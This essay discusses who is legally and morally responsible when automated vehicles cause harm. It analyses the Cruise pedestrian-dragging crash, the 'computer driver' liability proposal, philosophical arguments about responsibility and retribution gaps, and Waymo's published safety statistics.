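Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have proposed a way to hold a company to account for such a crash without identifying an employee who did wrong. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, ask legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver". A claim would then work as follows:

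1. The computer driver owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver.
2. It breaches this duty if it drives less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances, a test that Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, spell out.
3. If the breach causes harm, the manufacturer has to pay.
4. The manufacturer can argue that other people, including the victim, share the fault.

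Koopman (2023) stresses in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the standard is a reasonable driver, which is more demanding than the standard of an average driver. A good overall record is no defence either. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide".

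The proposal uses the language of fault, but it makes the manufacturer strictly liable. The manufacturer has to pay if the car drove badly, even if everyone who built the car took great care, so a finding that the computer driver was negligent does not show that anyone at the company deserves blame.

Koopman and Widen did not use the Cruise crash as an example because its facts were still under investigation when they wrote. Those facts are now clear enough to try using it as one.

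The car owed the woman a duty of care, as any driver would. Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive human would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's own consultants thus conceded that the car fell short of the standard. The usual excuse of having no time to think does not apply, because a careful driver only had to stay put.

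The woman had already been hit twice before the car pulled over, so the company would owe compensation only for the harm that the pull-over added. Koopman says the dragging undoubtedly made her injuries much worse. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the car, which supports his view, but a court would need medical evidence to separate the harm done by the dragging from her earlier injuries.

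Cruise could argue that others shared the fault, since the Nissan's driver had put the pedestrian in its car's path and she had crossed against the signal. Her mistake helps explain why she was in the road, but it has little to do with why a stationary car moved off with her underneath. A court might well give it no weight for those later injuries.

### The first impact, and a careful human in the same lane

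By the same test, however, a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the woman in the Cruise car's first impact. The Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent estimated that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and that the car needed just over a second more to stop.

A computer can react faster than a human driver. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, but that was the moment she landed in its lane, so it would have had to react instantly. Braking when the Nissan hit her would have left about two seconds to spare. The software compared her predicted path and the Nissan's with the car's own route, but it did not consider that she and the Nissan might collide.

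Koopman mainly criticizes the car for speeding up earlier, by about 8 mph, while the woman was crossing its lane. It did so because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian. Koopman reads this as a duty to slow down, but the wording could also allow a driver not to slow down if they judge the gap correctly, as the car did. Many careful drivers would still have held back when they saw someone walk out against the signal. If the car had done the same, it would have been further away and moving more slowly when she landed in front of it.

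Whether the car failed the test at this stage therefore depends on what a careful human would notice. The car did as well as could be expected of someone with good eyesight and human reflexes, but perhaps not of someone who would also notice that the situation was turning strange. Koopman complains that Exponent switched between standards, crediting the car with robotic confidence when it sped up and excusing it by human reaction times when it braked late. The complaint is fair, and a court using the computer-driver test would have to judge the car against the same careful human throughout the crash.

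### The pull-over as a defective design

Mukherjee and Chang analyse the crash in terms of defective design, the kind of claim that the Miami jury upheld against Tesla. They ask whether Cruise should have designed the car's response to a collision differently, rather than how a human would have driven. They argue that the pull-over design was brittle, that the danger was foreseeable, and that Cruise's competitors had safer alternatives.

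The conclusion is plausible, but some of their evidence is weak. They cite documents in which Waymo and Mobileye, two other developers of automated driving, describe bringing a car to a safe stop. Waymo's describes braking to a full stop, but Mobileye's mentions only a "minimal risk maneuver", and Cruise's pull-over was meant to be a maneuver of that kind. They also treat the recall as evidence that Cruise should have known about the problem, although a company can learn of a defect from the crash that prompts a recall. Cruise's software is better evidence, because it already included an emergency stop for other collisions. Using that stop whenever the car had hit something it could not identify would have blocked traffic for only a few seconds.

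Cruise would probably lose under either approach, but the two can give different results. If a well-designed car runs a red light once because of an error that no reasonable alternative design would have removed, the manufacturer would have to pay under the computer-driver proposal, since a human who did that would normally be negligent, but a claim for defective design might fail. The first impact in San Francisco could have the opposite result. A careful human may have been unable to avoid it, but if a modest change to the software would have made the car brake when the Nissan hit someone, omitting that change could be a design defect.

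A claim for defective design is also expensive, because it usually requires experts who can examine the software and propose a better version. The expense is worthwhile for a death or a crushed leg but not for a dented door and a sore neck. For this reason, Koopman and Widen want to keep ordinary negligence claims for routine crashes, with product liability still available.

### Objections to both approaches

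Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, an article in a transport newsletter, argues that driving as safely as a competent and careful human is too low a standard for a machine. It says driverless cars should be about ten times safer than human drivers overall and no worse in any particular setting, citing the more than 40,000 deaths that human driving caused in 2023. But many of those deaths involved drivers who were drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, and such driving would fail the computer-driver test. The objection is stronger when a machine can easily do what no human can, like braking within a fraction of a second. Defective-design law handles these cases better, because it compares the car with a better car.

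A different objection is that a machine does not make decisions as drivers do. Emmons (2020), in *Reasonable Robot Standard*, notes that people take the awful situation into account when they judge a driver's choice in an emergency, whereas an automated car's reactions are settled in advance. Emmons asks whether the car's choice to kill one person rather than five would count as premeditated. Calling the Cruise car's pull-over premeditated would be unfair, since nobody planned to drag anyone. But Emmons is right that the allowance people make for a driver's panic should not apply here.

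Marchant (2020), a law professor at Arizona State University, worries that manufacturers could end up paying more in total even as crashes become rarer, because they would be liable for crashes that drivers and their insurers pay for now. He also expects juries to be harsh on exotic AI and to award punitive damages more often. The first worry applies especially to the computer-driver proposal, which makes one company liable for every careless manoeuvre. That company could include the cost in its fares, though, and a fleet that crashes less should cost less to insure. The proposal may even help manufacturers with juries, since jurors would compare the car with a kind of driver they know and would have less reason to read the company's emails.

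Any evidence of blame, however, would be in those emails. Judging Cruise's managers would require knowing who approved an automatic pull-over, whether anyone tested it with a person under the car, and whether anyone objected. The Uber investigators found that managers had caught 18 test drivers with phones and carried on. Nothing comparable has come out about Cruise and this failure. But the company did choose, with California's permission, to run its cars without a human supervisor inside, and kept doing so after a series of incidents in which the cars obstructed emergency crews. Koopman thinks this was premature and driven by commercial interests, but he cites no internal document about the decision.

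After the crash, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking the woman through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Hardly anyone would have predicted the exact sequence, but cars run people over, and some of those people end up underneath. An engineer deciding whether a car should move after a collision needs to foresee only that someone might be under it. On the published evidence, failing to plan for this looks like negligence, but the evidence does not support a charge of recklessness.

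## The empty taxi: the argument that nobody is responsible

Cruise looks negligent because its engineers could have planned for a person under the car. Another developer might plan carefully, test thoroughly, and still have one of its cars kill somebody. Some philosophers think sometimes nobody is responsible for such a death.

In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem* (2024), the philosopher David Danks and the computing professor Mike Kirby imagine a self-driving taxi without passengers that parks itself to reduce congestion. On its way to a customer who has hailed it, the taxi hits and injures a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Suppose instead that the pedestrian dies, and that the developer also operates the fleet and tested the car with due care.

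### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from ordinary machines. An operator who relies on the manual's description of what a machine will do takes responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

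Machines that learn do not fit this division, because neither side can predict what they will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Another of his examples is a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child. The programmers may have chosen a sound learning method, but what the machines did depended on what they encountered later.

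Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom a court should try. Blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the officer who sent the aircraft would be unfair if the aircraft really chose its own targets, and nobody can punish a machine.

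Applied to the taxi, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a death only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody at the developer controlled what the taxi did at the crosswalk or could have foreseen it.
3. So nobody at the developer is to blame for the death.
4. The customer had even less control, and a taxi cannot deserve blame.
5. So nobody is to blame for the death.

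This argument fits the taxi less well than it fits the lift and the bomber. Matthias's most persuasive examples are machines that keep learning while people use them. A developer can freeze its software before release, so that every taxi runs a version the developer has already tested. Matthias would reply that even a finished neural network is a black box, whose behaviour people can discover only by trying it out. That is a good reason to expect some surprises, but the developer still has far more control than the maker of the lift. A developer that let each taxi change its own driving on public roads would have chosen to give up that control, and tracing would lead back to that choice.

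Sparrow's bomber has reasons for what it does and knows what will happen. Sparrow accepts that weapons which are merely unpredictable resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* likewise makes the gap depend on how autonomous the robot is, and describes strong autonomy as acting for internal reasons in the light of experience. A taxi that fails to recognise a person in a crosswalk has no reason for hitting her, so it is much more like the shell than the bomber.

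Sparrow also thinks that programmers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility to whoever deploys it. A developer that runs its own fleet cannot do this, because it both programs and deploys the cars. But accepting a risk can be reasonable, so a developer that is responsible for taking the risk may still not be to blame for a resulting death.

Sparrow concludes that sending truly autonomous weapons to war would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each killing. Driving has no such requirement. When a child runs out in front of a slow, attentive driver, nobody is to blame, and few people conclude that careful drivers should not drive. Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. In one of his examples, a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay, and society bears the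 cost.

So a death without a culprit is not enough to create a responsibility gap. The taxi is more troubling than the child's accident because a human who drove into someone in a crosswalk would usually be at fault. The taxi has no driver to blame, but its driving is just as bad.

### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, legal philosopher John Danaher thinks that compensation is easier to arrange than punishment, because strict liability or an insurance fund can ensure that victims receive money. People also want wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to what they deserve, and he cites experiments in which they will even pay to punish someone who breaks a group's rules. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. But the robots will not deserve punishment, and often their makers won't either. Danaher calls this mismatch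 a retribution gap.

He thinks this kind of blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A developer that was only ordinarily negligent would therefore not deserve it, which leaves a retribution gap even though the developer was at fault and would owe compensation.

Danaher admits that someone who believes strictly in deserved punishment could deny that there is any gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He is more concerned about what people will do if they are frustrated that there is nobody to punish. They may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. Opponents of retribution may also have a chance to change how societies punish.

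The worry about the law seems exaggerated for road deaths, because prosecutors already charge few of the drivers who kill, as on Long Island, and many bereaved families go without the punishment they may want. Scapegoating is a more realistic danger, since a conscientious test driver in Vasquez's seat would have been easy to blame.

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that a desire for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. He wants people to take responsibility for such feelings, as they might for an implicit bias. This is the right advice if the developer was careful. But the pedestrian's family can't know whether it was careful until someone investigates, and their anger may prompt the investigation.

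Danaher also considers making senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. After the Second World War, a tribunal sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, even though his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Punishing managers who had taken every reasonable precaution would be similarly unjust. A rule covering only managers who knew or should have known of the danger would be fair, but it would require fault and so leave the careful developer unpunished.

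### Whether the taxi could be to blame

Danks and Kirby's own answer is that the taxi itself is sometimes responsible. They draw on medieval theologians, who asked how people could be responsible for their actions if an all-knowing God had made them. The theologians distinguished the intellect, which works out what a person could do, from the will, which chooses among those possibilities.

In The Conversation, Danks and Kirby say the developer's contribution is like the intellect. If the developer explicitly wrote down how the taxi should behave around crosswalks, the developer is responsible. But if someone painted the crosswalk in an unusual way, or the taxi learned something its designers did not intend, the action came mainly from the taxi's "will", and the taxi is responsible. They disagree with each other about what should follow from that.

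This answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of their article. They describe such a taxi's behaviour as essentially deterministic, and accept that it almost certainly lacks abilities that a moral agent needs, such as shaping its own values. Calling its selection mechanism a will does not give it those abilities. The answer would also treat equally dangerous developers differently. If one wrote its crosswalk rules by hand and another trained a neural network with the same flaw, only the first would be responsible.

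A machine would need much more than a selection mechanism to deserve blame. Danaher thinks it would have to know that its action could cause harm, and either intend the harm or be reckless or grossly negligent about it. Sparrow adds that it must be capable of suffering, because punishment has to involve suffering. He considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up, damaging it or destroying it, and argues that none of these would count as punishment unless we could feel sorry for the robot and would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent.

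We can scrap the taxi or correct its software without believing that it suffers, but these would then be repairs rather than punishment. It is also unclear what we would punish, since the program that drove the taxi into the pedestrian also runs in every other car in the fleet. And if a taxi could suffer, it would have moral claims of its own, so the developer would own a being with such claims and make it work as a driver.

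The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead defends punishing robots. Danaher uses the example of Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British television comedy, who beats his car with a branch when it breaks down. Punishing a robot taxi might do some good, for example by comforting victims, but that wouldn't make the taxi deserve it, any more than the beating makes Fawlty's car guilty.

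Religious writers have tended to place responsibility on the maker. Public Discourse (2026) applied the rabbinic law of the golem, an artificial creature of Jewish legend, to AI. A golem cannot answer for its actions, so it has no moral standing. When Rabbi Elijah of Chełm made one that grew dangerously large, he remained morally responsible for it. It scratched his face, but he destroyed it before it could do more harm. Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* makes a similar case for holding developers, corporations and governments responsible. Both are persuasive about where to look for a responsible human, but a careful maker and a careless one have the same relation to the golem, so whether the maker deserves blame depends on what they did about the danger.

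Blaming the machine could also help the people who deserve blame avoid it. Danaher describes a 2006 study in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomous it was, and less responsible if it explained what it was doing. He fears that companies could design robots to attract the blame. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, cite several studies in which people were quite willing to blame robots, and they also worry that this could let the humans behind the robots avoid blame.

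### Whether the developer could have foreseen it

The weakest step in the argument for a gap is the claim that the developer lacked the foresight needed for blame. We blame a driver who races through a town centre and hits a pedestrian because they could foresee that kind of harm, even though they could not predict whom they would hit. Gless and colleagues' zoo manager is in the same position. So is the developer, because nobody there could have predicted that this taxi would hit this woman on this evening, but a car hitting a pedestrian is one of the most foreseeable kinds of accident.

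Matthias replies that although makers can predict a learning machine statistically, this does not help to settle responsibility. Even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, he argues, a particular lift may still make a mistake. That is true, but makers of ordinary machines cannot guarantee against mistakes either. A developer can learn from the statistics how much danger it would impose on other people, which is what it needs to know to decide whether to release the car.

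The developer also had control over the risk. It could have delayed the release, limited the taxi to easier streets, or made it slow down at every crosswalk. It didn't control the turn of the wheel that killed the pedestrian, but a drunk driver who has passed out doesn't control the car either, and he is still responsible if it kills someone.

So if the developer is blameless, that is because it took due care, as we assumed, and not because the taxi is autonomous. Foreseeing that somebody may die is not enough for blame, because makers of ordinary cars foresee that too. The developer must also have been at fault, and to find out whether it was, we have to examine what it did before the crash.

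Matthias now seems to see the problem as partly one of power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he argued that to close the gap, society has to take on the biggest technology companies, along with rich people who can "afford to ignore every rule". If a company can escape blame by being powerful, its escape doesn't depend on how neural networks work.

### Supervisors and users

The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposes treating such a machine as an agent that acts under human supervision. As Kneer and Christen describe his view, supervisors can sometimes be responsible for harm caused by the people or machines they supervise. The idea suits a taxi fleet well because the developer sets each taxi's task and limits, collects its driving records, and can change its software or take it off the road.

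But a supervisor is normally to blame only for supervising badly, just as a car owner is to blame for a chauffeur's crash only if the owner also did something wrong. Nyholm's view therefore gives us a reason to examine the developer first, but not to condemn a developer that supervised well.

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, treat responsibility gaps as real and try to prevent them through design. They write about software built on generative AI, not cars, and require that at least one person have both decisive control and an informed understanding of what the system does. Their method helps engineers find places where nobody has both and write requirements for human oversight there. In a small trial, mostly with students, experts rated the resulting requirements higher on average than those from a standard method on six of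 seven measures.

A taxi developer could satisfy that rule before release by giving one person the authority to stop the release and the test results needed to decide. That person might still approve a car that later kills somebody, but nobody could then claim that no one was responsible for the decision. Having someone watch the road remotely could not satisfy the rule, since Cruise's staff connected too late to keep the car still.

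Others place responsibility on the people who use the cars. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014) argues that everyone who uses a driverless car knowingly exposes other people to a risk, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Users do nothing blameworthy, but they take part in a practice that harms others, so they should share the cost of that harm. The paper suggests a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on miles travelled.

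They reject holding the individual user responsible for a particular crash, because that user did the same as every other user and was only unlucky. This is plainly right about the customer who hailed the empty taxi. They also object to blaming users for failing to intervene when no human could have done so in time. They argue that a state that convicts such people defames them by telling the public that they did something wrong when they did not.

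For the taxi, a levy on fares would work well. Everyone who rides would pay a little, and the pedestrian's family would not have to prove fault. But if all fleets paid the same rate per mile, a developer whose cars killed twice as many people would pay no more. An insurer could avoid this by charging each fleet according to its record. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also want manufacturers to keep some liability, partly as an incentive to improve their cars, but not so much that they stop developing safer ones. These measures do not determine who deserves blame and are not meant to.

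### When hundreds of people contributed

Danaher has another reason for thinking that nobody will be a fitting target for punishment. Large teams build sophisticated robots, and no single member controls the result. Even if the makers deserve some blame, he thinks each person's share will be too small to match the harm. A developer may have hundreds of engineers, testers and managers, but the death is as bad as if one person had caused it.

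Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that a person can be fully responsible for a death without being solely responsible, and that one person's part in it neither reduces nor excuses anyone else's. In his example, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds the car up when its sensors indicate clear conditions, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear air. The owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. The dragging in San Francisco probably also took two errors together.

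Kiener thinks that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the crash, although neither did anything wrong. He means that the victims can fairly ask them to explain and justify what they did, and that Carol and Dan have to reply. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. On this account, the problem is that too many people are responsible. The pedestrian's family cannot question hundreds of employees, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

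A company can largely solve this problem in advance by naming the people who will answer for a release. It would not be arbitrary to question someone who took the job on those terms. Danaher's problem is harder if each of 300 people made a small careless mistake and the combination was lethal. Punishing each of them for homicide would be excessive. But either someone had the job of checking how the parts worked together, or the managers who organised the work were at fault for leaving it undone, as Uber's were. When many employees each have a small share of the blame, senior managers often have a large one.

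### The lorry driver's regret

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still think less of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels. He should feel what Williams called "agent-regret", a special regret that he was the one who did it, along with a wish to make amends. Kiener uses the example to support his idea of answerability, because a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck would insult the child's family.

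Agent-regret is different from moral luck, which occurs when how much blame someone deserves depends on things outside their control. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks a careful driver's blame does not depend on luck, since he is not to blame even if he kills a child who runs into the road. But if the driver was going slightly too fast, Nagel thinks he is a little to blame if nobody runs out, and very much to blame if he kills a child. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin find this absurd. Nobody drives entirely without risk to others, they argue, so there is no sharp line between a faultless driver, whose blame would not depend on luck, and a slightly careless one, whose blame would depend on it almost entirely.

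Whoever is right, luck matters much less for a developer. Suppose that a defect kills one person every 10 million miles. Someone who drove a car with this defect 10,000 miles a year would have about a one in a thousand chance of killing anyone that year. A fleet that drove 100 million miles would cause ten deaths on average, and the chance that it would cause none is about one in 22,000. Luck would still affect who died and when, but it would be almost certain that someone died. A developer that releases a dangerous car therefore can't claim, as a careless driver can, that thousands of others did the same without killing anyone.

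Agent-regret is harder to transfer to a company. Kiener thinks that everyone who contributed can fittingly feel it, including testers, regulators and consultants, but this includes too many people. The lorry driver's regret is so powerful because he was there, driving, and a single act of his killed the child. An engineer who worked on the taxi's cameras two years earlier will hear about the death from a colleague, and may never learn whether her work made any difference. She may be badly shaken, but her position is closer to that of someone who made the lorry's brakes than to the driver's.

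The manager who approved the release comes closest to the position of a human driver. If she had refused, the pedestrian would be alive, and she may well lie awake thinking about it. But she made a decision about a whole fleet, perhaps months earlier, and if the cars are safer than human drivers, other people may be alive because of that decision.

*Driving with the Machine* (Story, 2022) argues that people who use self-driving cars should feel a special regret about a crash even if they are blameless, because they chose to take the car out. Story was writing about a Tesla owner who sat at the wheel and corrected the car's mistakes. The argument is much weaker for the customer who hailed the empty taxi. She might reasonably feel uneasy, since the taxi would have stayed parked without her request, but it would be cruel to tell her that she ought to feel what the lorry driver feels.

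So probably nobody is connected to the pedestrian's death in quite the way Williams's lorry driver is connected to the death he causes. In one way this is a gain, because the lorry driver did nothing wrong and may never recover, and nobody would bring back human drivers so that someone can suffer like that.

But the family may lose the acknowledgement that their daughter mattered. A driver can give it by visiting them, telling them what happened and saying how sorry he is, but a letter from a company's legal department can't. The developer may also be unable to explain the death as the driver could, since nobody can question a neural network about what it detected. Still, the loss is smaller than it looks, because many families never get such a visit. Some drivers flee, as the Nissan's driver did in San Francisco, and others say nothing because they fear prosecution.

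### Taking responsibility without fault

A company can make up for much of this loss. The philosopher David Enoch thinks that Williams's driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can and should make himself responsible by an act of will. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener answers that the driver was answerable all along, and that by stepping forward he allows the family to hold him answerable without treating him unfairly.

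For the taxi, this could mean that a named executive meets the family, explains what the investigation found, accepts the company's duty to pay, and reports back when engineers have corrected the fault. The executive would then have real duties, and the family could rightly complain if she neglected them. Cruise did nearly the opposite when it left the dragging out of its reports. A developer can also make amends by changing how every car in its fleet drives, which the lorry driver can't do.

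But taking responsibility does not make anyone culpable. A person can volunteer to pay a debt she does not owe, but accepting blame for a death does not make it true that she was careless. If the executive did nothing wrong, her statement that she takes full responsibility does not justify punishing her. If someone at the company did do something wrong, her apology should not replace finding out who it was.

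Kiener goes further and suggests that a fair system of answerability may leave no need for blame, unless an inquiry finds fault. The exception matters because people who knew the taxi was dangerous should not escape blame by giving the family an explanation.

### Three versions of the taxi

So far we have assumed that the developer was careful. To see how much depends on this, suppose the pedestrian was crossing on one of several dozen crosswalks that the city has painted in bright colours.

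In one version of the case, the developer's test records show that the taxi sometimes fails to recognise people on painted crosswalks, and a manager postpones the repair until after the launch. She had control, because she could have delayed the launch or kept the taxis off streets with such crosswalks, and she knew of the danger. If she understood how serious it was, she was reckless, and the premises about unpredictable machines do not excuse her. Matthias suggests that a maker might escape responsibility for selling a learning machine if it advertised the dangers properly. That may be fair to a buyer who reads the manual, but a pedestrian has not agreed to the risk.

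In another version, nobody knew of the defect, but reasonable testing would have found it. The developer tested the taxi only on crosswalks with white stripes. *Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"* argues that designers have a duty to test their cars, as far as practicable, in the situations drivers will tend to face. It illustrates the limit of this duty with an automated junction that fails in heavy rain. Designers should expect such rain in a place with a rainy season, but perhaps not in a desert.

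Colourful crosswalks are common in this city, so the developer should expect its cars to meet them. If it lists 20 crosswalk designs, 10 kinds of light, 5 kinds of weather and 10 ways of crossing the road, that makes 10,000 combinations, which a simulator can run. Leaving a design that is on dozens of the city's streets out of those tests is negligent, and it may be grossly negligent if the developer had maps showing those crosswalks.

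But the developer cannot test everything. Five more factors with ten possibilities each would bring the number of combinations to a billion. In the last version, the developer has tested the painted crosswalks in sun, rain and darkness, and the taxi passed. Then low sunlight reflects off the polished tank of a passing lorry onto wet paint, and for about a second the software fails to recognise the woman. The tests included each condition, but nobody had reason to suspect this combination. The failure was unforeseeable, and nobody at the developer is to blame.

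The writers did not discuss these three versions, so the table applies the conditions they set out elsewhere.

| View | Known defect left unfixed | Defect that reasonable testing would have found | Unforeseeable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Developer responsible, at least if it hid the danger | Developer responsible if the car has a flaw in its construction | Nobody responsible |
| Sparrow | Developer responsible | Developer responsible, because it was negligent | Developer responsible for accepting the risk, unless the taxi is truly autonomous |
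| Danaher | Managers deserve punishment if they were reckless | Punishment only for gross negligence | Nobody deserves punishment |
| Danks and Kirby | Mainly the taxi, if it learned the behaviour | Mainly the taxi, if it learned the behaviour | Mainly the taxi, if it learned the behaviour |
| Nyholm | Developer responsible as a bad supervisor | Developer responsible as a bad supervisor | No bad supervision to blame |
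| Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin | Developer liable | Developer keeps some liability | Users share the cost |
| Kiener | Developer's staff answerable, and some to blame | Developer's staff answerable, and some to blame | Developer's staff answerable, but not to blame |

Danks and Kirby's view does worst on this test, because it depends on whether the taxi learned its behaviour rather than on what the developer knew. Most of the others, including Matthias and Sparrow, the best-known defenders of the gap, agree that the developer is responsible for a known defect. They differ mainly about unforeseeable failures, and much of that disagreement is about what "responsible" means. The same person can hold that nobody deserves blame for such a failure, that the developer should pay, and that its staff owe the family an explanation.

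The developer can also claim only once that a particular failure was unforeseeable. The morning after the crash, its engineers can begin to find out what happened, and every other taxi in the fleet has the same flaw. If the developer keeps sending unrepaired taxis over painted crosswalks and another pedestrian dies in the same way, it has left a known defect unfixed.

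## The Waymo record: whether deaths caused by a safer machine are different

The careful developer of the empty taxi was imaginary, but Waymo now has a record long enough to compare with human driving. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If those cars are much safer than people, a death that one of them causes might seem easier to forgive than a death caused by a careless driver. Some philosophers go further and think that human driving will come to need an excuse. Others think that a death caused by a machine differs from other road deaths however good the machine's record is.

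### What Waymo has published

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the newest figures in September 2026. They come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It takes the crash data for human drivers from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little to compare.

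| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 841 |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and those that injured cyclists fell by 86%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

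The 95% figure is the most striking, but it depends on very few events. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had three. That gap is too wide to be explained by chance, but three more crashes would lower the figure to 90%.

Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because insurers mostly pay for injuries to others when their customer is liable. A study of 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers, and 90% fewer than against people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo wrote the study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, as NBC Bay Area notes, so it is not independent.

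### Outside checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has made such a check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figures.

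The results varied by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so that result probably means little. Waymo also reports a 90% reduction in crashes with injuries in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash, so either one alone would be misleading.

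IIHS mainly criticizes the federal data. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash per mile, and evidence that Waymo's cars are safe does not show that driverless cars in general are.

Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, a critical article first published by Bloomberg, answers "We Don't Know", though he accepts that automated cars will not drive drunk or high. Waymo's comparison reflects that advantage because it includes drunk human drivers. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a careful, sober driver could fairly ask for a stricter one. Waymo replies that nobody has counted the miles that sober, attentive people drive. But suppose their rate of serious crashes is only a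 quarter of the average, or about 0.05 per million miles. Waymo's three crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03, so its cars would still have the lower rate.

A more awkward problem is that Waymo combines the miles from all versions of its software. A new release may drive differently from the ones that earned the record, whereas a person with twenty years of clean driving will be the same driver next week. Waymo explains that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, and it relies on separate tests before each release. Its cars also avoid some of the hardest conditions. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars keep to city roads mapped in advance, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

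### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. About 12 people died for every billion miles that Americans drove in 2024, and the federal estimate for 2025 was slightly lower. At the 2024 rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. By June 2026, its cars had been in two fatal crashes in the five areas, each killing one person. Two deaths over that distance are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 27 per billion miles, so they can't show whether Waymo is better or worse than the national average.

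The comparison is also crude. The national rate includes freeways, country roads and lorries. It is based on deaths, while Waymo's figure of two is the number of its vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Fatal crashes often involve two or more vehicles, so the equivalent figure for human drivers is higher than the number of deaths suggests. Both crashes count against Waymo even if other people caused them.

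If there were still only two deaths after a little over 600 million miles, the range would no longer include the national rate. Waymo's total grew by around 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. At that pace it would reach that mileage in early 2028, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

Until then, the evidence about deaths is indirect. Serious injuries and deaths tend to have the same causes, so a large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, but they fit the idea that a car that never speeds and has no drunk driver would avoid many fatal crashes.

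### The fatal crashes so far

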